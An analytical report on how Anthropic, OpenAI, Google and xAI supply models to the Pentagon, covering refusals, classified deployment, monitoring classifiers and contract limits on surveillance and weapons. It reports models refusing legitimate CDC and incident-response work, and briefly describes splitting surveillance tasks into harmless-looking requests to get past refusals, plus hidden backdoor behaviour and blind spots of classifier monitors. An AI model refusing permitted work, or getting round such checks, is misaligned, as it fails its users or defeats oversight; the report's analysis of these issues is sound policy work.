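The experience of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the best argument for special versions. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. The court's order doesn't reproduce the prompts, but they probably concerned pathogens. Developers train public models to be careful with biology that could help someone make a weapon, and an epidemiologist's question about how a virus spreads can closely resemble one from someone who wants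 to spread it.

When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited the agency's mission and expertise. In an email to the Pentagon the following winter, Amodei called the issue "almost resolved". Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in their case against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that the CDC thought Anthropic had been malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

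A public model has to give the same answer to everyone who asks a question, both the many with good reasons and the few who intend harm. An agency knows who its staff are, so a developer can safely relax some of the model's refusals for them. The CDC had trouble because it used a model without that adjustment.

A private company ran into the same problem in 2026 after an OpenAI model broke into its systems. Refusals by US frontier models hampered the company's response, and it had to use a Chinese model, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Investigating a break-in often means asking how an attack works, which is also what an attacker would ask. A government version wouldn't have helped this company, which needed a way to prove to the developer that it was the victim.

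Both cases support relaxing particular refusals for people whose work requires it. They give much less support to a model that rarely refuses anything.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a national security model that would rarely refuse requests. The request appeared in two documents released through The Intercept's freedom of information lawsuit. One of them, a version of OpenAI's prototype agreement labelled "P00003", listed the testing, evaluation and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defined mission models as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". The document is heavily redacted, and the visible text doesn't explain what the problem sets are or which requests the models should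 stop refusing.

A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government both signed an expanded version of P00003 on 6 February 2026. The two sides and The Intercept have been unable to settle whether the signed version included the definition.

Nate Evans, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it.

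The government's account changed several times. None of the released papers was marked as a draft, and a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that the document might be a draft but was unsure what it was. Tiedeman promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without saying when. No corrected version appears to have become public by early December 2026.

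The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said that the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if the February version had contained it and a later amendment had removed it. Evans's statement rules out that possibility. OpenAI would be taking a considerable risk by lying about a document that the government might still have to release, so its account is fairly plausible. The lawyer's first answer is still hard to explain, and a copy of the signed text would settle the matter.

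Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals. At about the same time, Sam Altman said the Pentagon also wanted technical safeguards to make the models "behave as they should", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). An agency might want both, for example a model that answers any question about targeting but has safeguards against spying on Americans.

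Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". That may be right, but the phrase is too vague to tell. A refusal rate depends on the questions: the same model might refuse one in a thousand questions about supply routes and nearly every question about nerve agents. Almost any model could therefore meet a contract that doesn't specify the test questions. Some relaxation is unavoidable if the military wants help with targeting, since consumer ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes.

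The amendment of 27 February has the same heading above its redacted text, so OpenAI probably continued its work on mission models. It is still unknown how the signed contract defines these models, how often they refuse requests, and whether they refuse the uses that OpenAI says it has ruled out, though Evans told The Intercept that they do.

### Refusals as a check on illegal orders

These details matter because a refusal could stop a crime. US service members must obey lawful orders, but a court can convict them for carrying out a plainly illegal one. Large abuses also used to require many people, any of whom could refuse, resign or tell a member of Congress. A president who wanted files on thousands of critics, for example, would have needed many analysts to compile them. If a model does that work, a handful of people may be enough. The model's refusal may be the last obstacle on a system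 like Claude Gov, where the developer doesn't see how the model is used and the monitor doesn't block any requests.

Amodei has warned about this kind of surveillance, arguing that AI can combine scattered and individually harmless data, such as location records and browsing history, into a full picture of any American's life (Fortune, 2026). An agency could get around a model's refusal to do this work by splitting it into small requests that look harmless on their own.

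Pentagon officials reply that a vendor should not decide what soldiers may ask a model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that Congress, the president and the agencies make the rules, and that letting one company add its own is "not democratic", according to Breaking Defense. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Michael has also attacked Claude's constitution, the document of values that Anthropic builds into the model, and argued that a company's policy preferences inside a model could leave troops with equipment that doesn't work, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*.

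This argument has some merit. An officer can read a contract clause and argue about it before signing, but may discover a trained refusal only in the middle of an operation, with nobody to appeal to. But changing vendors doesn't solve the problem. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) pointed out that all the leading models, including Grok and ChatGPT, have instructions that guide their values. Even a model that complied with everything would reflect a choice by its developer.

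Khlaaf worries about models with few safeguards, but also about private companies deciding which safeguards a state's armed forces should have, because the laws of war place that responsibility on governments. If so, legislators or an independent regulator should decide what the models refuse to do.

Michael's objection is strongest when a model refuses lawful work, as at the CDC. It is much weaker when a model refuses a plainly illegal order, because the company adds nothing to what Congress has already prohibited. But a model usually can't tell the two apart, because it receives the prompt without the warrant, intelligence or legal advice behind it. Lawful surveillance of a suspected spy may look exactly like unlawful surveillance of a journalist. Trained refusals probably work best for the few requests that almost no lawful order would include.

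Model refusals are also a weaker check than human refusals. If one model on GenAI.mil declines a request, the user can try two others. An analyst who refuses an order can testify about it later, but the only record of a model's refusal may be a log that the agency controls. The check would be considerably stronger if someone outside the chain of command read those logs.

### What the companies have published about testing

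To judge whether a government model refuses the right requests, an outsider would need to know how often it refuses lawful ones and how often it complies with unlawful ones. None of the four companies appears to have published either figure for a government model.

Anthropic said that Claude Gov had "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but it didn't publish the results. Since Anthropic designed Claude Gov to refuse less on some subjects, at least some of the results ought to differ from those of its other models.

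According to the court's findings, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model's security and evaluate its behaviour before it goes into use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests. It does not run or supervise the tests, which makes them independent of the seller. But the Pentagon has more reason to look for refusals that hinder its staff than to find out whether the model would help with an illegal order.

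According to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), ChatGPT Mil went through months of security testing before its release. Like the clearances for Gemini and Grok, its Impact Level 5 clearance concerns data protection, so it is weak evidence of what the model will or won't do for its users.

The Pentagon's confidence in its own tests is also hard to judge. When it labeled Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, Michael warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The government's record of the decision included no discussion of the tests that the Pentagon and its contractors can run before deployment, or of why those tests would miss such biases. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, a category that includes the models now on GenAI.mil.

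## How a model is run on a classified network

When an ordinary customer uses a chatbot, the prompts travel over the internet to a data centre where the developer or a cloud company runs the model. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so someone has to bring a copy of the model inside. The developer may then know very little about how people use it. Claude was the first frontier model brought onto a classified network, through Palantir and Amazon Web Services (Vincent 2026). Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon has made far more information public about Claude's deployment than about any competitor's.

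### From the company to the secret network

Before a company can support classified projects, the Pentagon vets it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A facility clearance covers the organisation, and employees who will handle classified information also need personal clearances. At this stage the developer still has the weights, and the government has not yet sent the model any prompts.

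The Pentagon separately authorises the computer system that will hold the data, using its Impact Levels. Level 2 is for information that is public or close to it, levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and levels 6 and 7 are for classified information.

Claude received authorisation for levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, along with the highest rating from FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for approving cloud services. By then it had been available at level 6 for about seven months, because the accreditation belongs to the hosting system and Palantir already had an accredited one, which Axios described as among Palantir's most strictly vetted. A newcomer whose partner has an accredited system can therefore reach secret data before it has all the approvals for less sensitive data.

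Next, the company delivers the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, which holds the main government contract and builds other firms' products into its own. In Anthropic's case, the court found it undisputed that the company's only role in deployment is to provide the model. After delivery, a copy of the weights is in a classified cloud that Anthropic doesn't control.

A cloud provider can let users send prompts to a model without letting them copy its weights. The public record doesn't show whether anyone at the Pentagon or Palantir could copy Claude's weights or train the model further, which would let them try to remove its refusals.

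The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the model, and Anthropic hears only what they choose to pass on.

A model that passes can answer questions, but it needs data and tools to be of much use in an operation. It gets them from a larger system such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, military software that combines data from many sources for commanders and analysts. The software grew out of Project Maven, which Google employees protested against in 2018. With access to tools, Claude can also act as an agent.

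The prime contractor has a lot of influence because its engineers build the software that selects which data the model receives and passes on its answers. They may also be able to see prompts, depending on their clearances and how the customer has set up the system. Anthropic's usage policy went through the same intermediary, since the firms that agreed to it were the Pentagon's platform partners. If an officer using Maven had broken the policy, Anthropic would have had to raise it first with Palantir, which it relied on to reach the customer.

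*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous official who said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the set-up of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal, which had no API (the interface that lets other software call a model), no way to build agents and no access to the official's inbox. This is one person's estimate about unclassified work, but it suggests that an agency can have a frontier model and still get little out of it without these connections.

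Once people start using the model for real work, their prompts and its answers stay on the classified network, where the government can log them. Anthropic doesn't see the prompts or the scores that Claude Gov's monitor gives them.

Finally, a newer model replaces the old one. A deployed Claude model doesn't learn from its users or get worse over time, and Anthropic can't patch it, so any improvement requires delivering a new model and the customer has to repeat its testing. Classified users can easily end up a version or two behind the public. The old copy stays until the operators delete it, because Anthropic can't delete it remotely.

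### Two designs

OpenAI has described a different set-up for the classified work it agreed to in February 2026. The evidence for Anthropic's set-up is stronger because it comes from sworn statements that the government did not rebut in court, while OpenAI's account comes from a company blog post with a few extracts from the contract.

| | Anthropic, as the court found | OpenAI, as OpenAI describes it |
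|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | A fixed model, delivered to the Pentagon or a prime contractor | Use of a model that runs only in the cloud |
| Where the weights are | In a classified cloud that others run | In the classified cloud; custody not stated |
| Who runs the safety stack | Nobody at Anthropic; a limited monitor records scores | OpenAI, with "full discretion" |
| Who sees the prompts | The customer and perhaps its contractors, but not Anthropic | OpenAI's classifiers; how much its staff see is not stated |
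| Can the company alter the model or shut it down? | No | It can update the classifiers; shutdown not stated |
| Company staff involved | They respond to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
| What enforces the limits | The contract | The contract, the classifiers and the staff |
| Remedy for a breach | A contract dispute, if Anthropic learns of the breach | OpenAI could end the contract |

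The Pentagon's case against Anthropic centred on whether the company could monitor or shut down its models after deployment. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", meaning the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

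Anthropic has a much stronger case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record that described how a backdoor would work, and by August government lawyers had backed away from the claim. Any developer could still, in principle, train a hidden behaviour into a model before delivering it, and that behaviour would need no connection afterwards. This is a reason to test the models of all suppliers.

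The same facts also weaken Anthropic's two restrictions, because a supplier can't give the military complete independence and also police what it does. If the company can't see or stop anything, it can't sabotage an operation, but it also can't tell whether the Pentagon is using Claude for mass surveillance.

OpenAI's design gives the supplier more control. If OpenAI can update a classifier that blocks prompts, it can in principle interrupt a military user mid-task, which is what Michael said he feared from Anthropic. Yet the Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI on the day it moved to blacklist Anthropic. Perhaps the contract's section on system oversight, which the Pentagon has withheld, limits OpenAI's power, or perhaps technical control wasn't the Pentagon's main objection. Such limits are somewhat more likely in future contracts, because President Trump's June 2026 memorandum told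 agencies to make sure that no vendor can disable or degrade a system that a mission depends on. A classifier that blocks a targeting request during an operation would arguably do that.

### Can OpenAI verify that the Pentagon keeps its word?

OpenAI says its architecture will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Whether it can do so depends on what information the classifiers and cleared staff have access to.

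A classifier can block an exchange or flag it for a person to read. It is most likely to catch explicit requests, but it may also be good at detecting unusually heavy use. Mass surveillance requires a lot of processing, so a system that asked the same question about 50,000 people would leave a noticeable pattern even if each prompt looked innocent. To detect that pattern, OpenAI would need to keep records across users and over time, and it hasn't said whether it can.

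Other violations depend on facts that aren't in the text. The contract bars "intentional" domestic surveillance and "deliberate" tracking of US persons, but a prompt may not show the analyst's intention or the target's nationality. A classifier also can't detect whether a human considered the model's recommendation before a strike or just clicked "approve", because it processes only the model's inputs and outputs.

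OpenAI says its model can't be used in fully autonomous weapons because it runs only in the cloud, and such weapons would need it on an "edge" device, such as a computer aboard a drone. The cloud restriction is an obstacle for a weapon that has to keep working when an enemy jams its communications. It's less of an obstacle for a weapon with a good data link, which could send images to a cloud model and act on the reply, or for a system that picks targets before launch. OpenAI's claim that autonomous use "cannot happen" therefore seems too strong, although the restriction does make it harder.

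On 2 March 2026 OpenAI added a limit that is much easier to check. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. A supplier that knows which organisations have accounts can check this without reading any prompts, but it would miss an analyst elsewhere in the Pentagon who ran a query for a colleague at the NSA.

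Cleared staff could fill some of the gaps, since an engineer who works beside the users learns what they are trying to do. But a clearance only makes someone eligible to see classified information. Officials must also decide that the person needs to know about each programme, and they would have good reason to keep a supplier's employee out of one that broke the supplier's rules. OpenAI hasn't explained what "in the loop" means. It could mean that researchers review flagged prompts every day, or that they are available when a classifier wrongly blocks something.

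If an engineer sees a violation, telling the press would probably be a crime, and so would telling an OpenAI executive who lacks the right clearance. The engineer could tell cleared colleagues at OpenAI or the officials running the programme, though those officials may be the people responsible. The engineer could also go to the Pentagon's inspector general or members of Congress through approved channels. OpenAI's post mentions none of these options. The only remedy it gives is that the company could terminate the contract, "as with any contract", which OpenAI says it doesn't expect to need to do.

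Ending a contract might not quickly end the government's use of a model. When the government broke with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that the company would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and President Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the phase-out. A supplier that tried to leave during a war could face similar pressure.

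OpenAI will probably be able to detect some violations that Anthropic could not, and to block a few of them. But "verify" is too strong a word, because for most of what the red lines cover, the absence of classifier flags wouldn't be good evidence of compliance.

### Google and xAI

Hardly anything is public about how Google and xAI run their models on classified networks, although the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements cover both companies. Neither appears to have published anything comparable to OpenAI's post, so outsiders don't know who runs the filters, whether company staff can see prompts or whether either company could withdraw its model.

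At least some people working on Maven appear to have used xAI's Grok. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that they had found it "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. He mentioned Google's Gemini only as an example of a model that might have fallen behind.

### What the military has used Claude for

The best-documented use is in Palantir's Maven toolkit. Breaking Defense reported that Claude was used there on classified networks, and Michael indirectly confirmed this when he described moving Maven to other models. Neither specified which Maven functions relied on Claude.

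There is also good evidence that Claude was used in the Iran conflict. On 17 March 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, discussed replacing the Anthropic products then in use in US operations there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Stanley had no obvious reason to exaggerate the Pentagon's reliance on a company it had just blacklisted. Press reports that Central Command used Claude to help identify targets are harder to check.

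The evidence that Claude was used in Venezuela is weaker. News reports in February 2026, citing unnamed people, said that US forces had used Claude through Palantir in the January operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro. The reports did not specify what Claude did, which could have been anything from summarising documents to helping plan the raid.

Michael stated in the lawsuit that, during active military operations, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation in a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not name the operation. The timing fits Venezuela, because Amodei had assured the Pentagon before 27 February that Anthropic did not object to that use. The court found no record of what concerned the executive, which could have been the law, ethics or Claude's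 ability to do the job. It also noted that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use.

The episode illustrates how little a supplier in Anthropic's position can find out. The company had no logs, so its executive asked another contractor. The Pentagon learned of the question and cited it as part of its reason for declaring Anthropic a national security risk. Other suppliers will have noticed, and some may decide that asking such questions is too risky.

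### Moving off Claude

On 5 March 2026, after the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The order had unusually strong backing, since the president and the defence secretary had both announced the break in public. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

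Replacing Claude still took a long time. In mid-March Stanley expected to need more than a month just to start the transition for operations in Iran, although work to install other models had begun. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

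On 10 September, 189 days after the order, Michael estimated that "about 90%" had moved. He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Unless officials had granted extensions, the Pentagon had missed its own deadline. Michael didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or workloads, so the figure is hard to interpret. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10% could have included some of the most important ones.

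The move had probably finished by mid-October, at least for Maven. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Sankar should know about Maven, but Palantir sells the platform and benefits if customers believe it can swap models without disruption.

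Sankar's statement may also be too broad. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities that was not yet public. If the NSA was still using it in October, the Pentagon had removed Claude from its warfighting systems but had not stopped using Anthropic's models altogether.

None of these officials explained why the work took six or seven months. Copying a new model onto a server is presumably quick, but each replacement also had to go through security approval and testing. Engineers probably had to rework prompts and tools tuned for Claude, then check that analysts still got reliable answers. Vincent also reported that Anthropic's models were built deeply into other major vendors' systems, so the Pentagon couldn't replace them alone.

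It is unclear whether the replacements are better. Michael said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic", but he had led the negotiations against Anthropic and offered no test results. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude, because a fixed model on a classified network would have gone all year without updates while the Pentagon brought in new models from Anthropic's competitors.

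Seven months is fast for military procurement, and the Pentagon managed it during a conflict. No supplier should assume it is irreplaceable, but the Pentagon had several willing competitors to choose from and, most importantly, could keep using Claude until the replacements were ready. If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off in March and had done so, commanders in the Iran conflict would have been without it for more than a month. The Pentagon got through the transition partly because Anthropic lacked this ability, which the Pentagon had accused it of having.

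Several models are already approved and connected to Maven, so the Pentagon could probably drop one much faster next time. That protects it against losing a supplier and also makes OpenAI's threat to end its contract less of a deterrent.

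## Who decides what the military may use a model for

If a supplier's threat to leave has little effect, the Pentagon's use of its model depends mostly on what the contract allows. In an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026).

An "all lawful purposes" clause, as the companies usually call it, lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to Defense One (2026), an AI system now has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

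Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning a model not doing what people intend. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Many of the rules on military AI are department policy, so the department can expand what counts as "lawful" without a vote in Congress.

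### Anthropic's two exclusions and OpenAI's three red lines

Anthropic's two remaining bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, were incompatible with such a clause. Dario Amodei explained the bans in emails to the Pentagon's Emil Michael. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic thought that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause.

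The reliability objection could lapse as models improve. The surveillance objection gets stronger, because a better model can learn more from the same data.

The Pentagon objected to both exclusions because they apply regardless of what the law allows. OpenAI instead accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause and announced three red lines, covering the same two subjects and high-stakes automated decisions. It says the contract protects all three, but most of the wording it has published refers to existing law and policy, so the protection depends on what those rules allow.

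### Buying data about Americans

Phone apps and websites record where people go and what they read. Data brokers compile and sell these records, including to government agencies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's location history from a phone company. The Pentagon maintains that it needs no warrant to buy similar records from a broker.

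The most detailed account of the law is *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing supporting Anthropic from two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology. It's an advocate's brief, but it quotes government documents on the main points. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what agencies can demand from phone and internet providers but doesn't cover data brokers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) regulates several kinds of surveillance but doesn't explicitly mention purchases of data. A 2016 Pentagon manual lets staff collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a Pentagon function needs it, and it counts anything for sale to the public as publicly available.

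The remaining question is whether the Constitution restricts these data purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that doesn't address purchases. The civil liberties groups disagree, but the Supreme Court had not settled the question as of their March 2026 brief. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2026) that an agency could buy massive amounts of data, use AI to analyse it and end up "in effect, engaging in mass surveillance" without breaking any law.

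Pentagon agencies have bought phone location data for years. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and that its staff needed only internal approval to search it. Special Operations Command bought a tool called Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere.

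OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, seems to have misunderstood what the law allows. Asked on X whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed out that a declassified intelligence report from 2022 describes this activity. If Mulligan's colleagues made the same mistake, OpenAI may have accepted the word "lawful" believing it ruled out more than it does.

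### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote for itself. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, and it requires developers to test them in realistic conditions before anyone uses them. It also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them or require a person to approve each strike. A commander could arguably exercise the "appropriate" judgment it calls for by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision.

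### OpenAI's clauses of 28 February

The contract text that OpenAI published on 28 February permits use "for all lawful purposes" and then adds limits:

- The model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- It will not take over other high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require a human's approval.
- The Pentagon will not use it for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", as consistent with a list of surveillance laws.
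- The Pentagon will not use it for domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits.

The weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control, a condition that OpenAI's red line doesn't include. Directive 3000.09 calls for human *judgment*, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it never requires human *control* and that the clause forbids very little. Bloomberg Government noticed the same gap in Sam Altman's announcement, which promised "human responsibility for the use of force", a phrase that is close to existing Pentagon policy and falls short of Anthropic's ban.

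The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness. OpenAI gives a "social credit" system, which scores citizens on their behaviour, as an example of what it wants to prevent. If no rule requires a human to approve the scores, the clause doesn't prohibit such a system.

Two adjectives in the surveillance wording are ambiguous. Monitoring is arguably not "unconstrained" if the agency has any approval procedure, however weak, and the Pentagon could say that information anyone can buy isn't "private". SiliconANGLE noted that the February wording didn't prevent the use of personal data from brokers.

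### The additions of 2 March

OpenAI went back to the Pentagon within days. Altman said the company had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic but that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026).

The new text, "consistent with applicable laws", bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In a second sentence, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data it has bought.

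The explicit mention of purchased data addressed the largest gap in the February text, but several words can still be interpreted in different ways.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are the most worrying because of how intelligence agencies have used such words before. Section 702 of FISA lets the government target foreigners abroad without a warrant. The programme has nearly 300,000 targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans in contact with a target. Officials call the collection of Americans' communications "incidental", and analysts can search them later without a warrant. By the same logic, the Pentagon could buy a worldwide dataset to study foreigners and describe the inclusion of Americans as unintentional. Tech Policy Press listed incidental collection among the issues the deal leaves unresolved. A former Pentagon official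 who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card".

The published text doesn't define "surveillance" either. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would apply the word to compiling dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point is fair. FISA defines electronic surveillance by how the government acquires information, so analysing data it already holds may not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" could also imply watching someone over time, in which case a single query would not be covered.

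"Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the Pentagon must obey the law and also refrain from domestic surveillance, or that it must refrain only from the surveillance that the law already forbids. Under the second reading, the sentence adds almost nothing to existing law.

The wording "the Department understands" is weaker than a plain prohibition, but it might help OpenAI in a dispute, because the Pentagon would have trouble arguing that the contract permits tracking Americans with purchased data after stating in writing that it understood the contract to forbid this.

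The Intercept concluded in September 2026 that the deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. That is about right for weapons but probably too harsh about surveillance. The March text gives OpenAI a decent argument against an official who knowingly uses bought data to track particular Americans, but much less protection against bulk analysis done for another stated purpose. This assumes that nothing in the unpublished parts of the contract overrides the published ones. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up the matter only by releasing the contract.

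### Did OpenAI freeze the law?

OpenAI says its models must stay within current surveillance and weapons standards even if the government later relaxes them, because its contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". If so, this would be a valuable protection, because the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limits by rewriting its own policy.

The published text supports the claim for one rule at most. The testing requirement cites Directive 3000.09 by date, 25 January 2023. The clause on human control has no date and refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires". The surveillance clauses cite the National Security Act of 1947 and FISA of 1978, but those years are part of the laws' names. Congress has amended both laws many times, and nobody would read the contract as restoring the 1978 version of FISA. "Applicable law" most naturally means the law in force at the time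 of use.

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that OpenAI's national security lead said the company had intended "all lawful use" to mean uses that were lawful when the contract was signed. The essay argues that contract law doesn't usually work that way. An unpublished clause could still hold the contract to the rules in force at signing. Without one, the version of Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered in June 2026 could change what OpenAI's contract permits.

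### What the exclusion of the NSA covers

Neither of the two new contract sentences includes the assurance that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services. Carson doubts that the contract includes it at all, because it would keep the models from the agencies that analyse intelligence on the war with Iran. Rozenshtein thinks a real exclusion would be in the contract rather than in a tweet.

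The exclusion may not last either. OpenAI's post says that work for these agencies would need "a new agreement", while Altman called it a "follow-on modification", which sounds easier to arrange. Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

Even a binding exclusion would not cover all the Pentagon bodies that buy data about Americans. It would cover the DIA, but probably not Special Operations Command, which bought Locate X, or US Cyber Command, which is a military command and has bought internet traffic records that can reveal Americans' browsing. Cyber Command is an awkward case for OpenAI because, as Poulson reported, the two had an active contract on the day of the NSA announcement. A general who used to lead both the command and the NSA also now sits on OpenAI's board. The contract was for training on OpenAI's platform, so it isn't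 evidence that the command used OpenAI's models on purchased data about Americans.

### Google and xAI

Google agreed in late April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The known wording comes from The Information, as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The two sides agree that the system "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

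Google's "should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "shall not". The grammar also leaves unclear whether the phrase about human oversight applies only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, mass surveillance is acceptable as long as a human supervises it. Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, since it counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons. But Google agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, while OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

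Google can still turn down particular projects. Tom's Hardware reports that Google left the Pentagon's drone swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review. Leaving kept Google's engineers out of that programme but does not limit what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). No exclusions in its contract are public. All eight companies in the Pentagon's May announcement had accepted similar wording, as DefenseScoop reported, two months before Hegseth's deadline.

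### An example: profiles of protesters

Suppose a Pentagon office responsible for the security of military bases buys location data for every phone in a large city. It picks out 5,000 phones that were near an anti-war protest. The data has no names, so the office asks a model to work out who owns each phone from where it is at night. The model then adds each person's employer, place of worship and social media posts, and writes a one-page profile of each person. The stated purpose is to find people who might attack a base.

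It's uncertain whether this would be lawful, though the Pentagon interprets the law as allowing it to buy the data. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records about how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it has an exception for authorised law enforcement. A court might well rule against the office, but the office's lawyers would first decide whether it could go ahead, and the protesters would probably never find out.

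The result under each contract depends on the wording:

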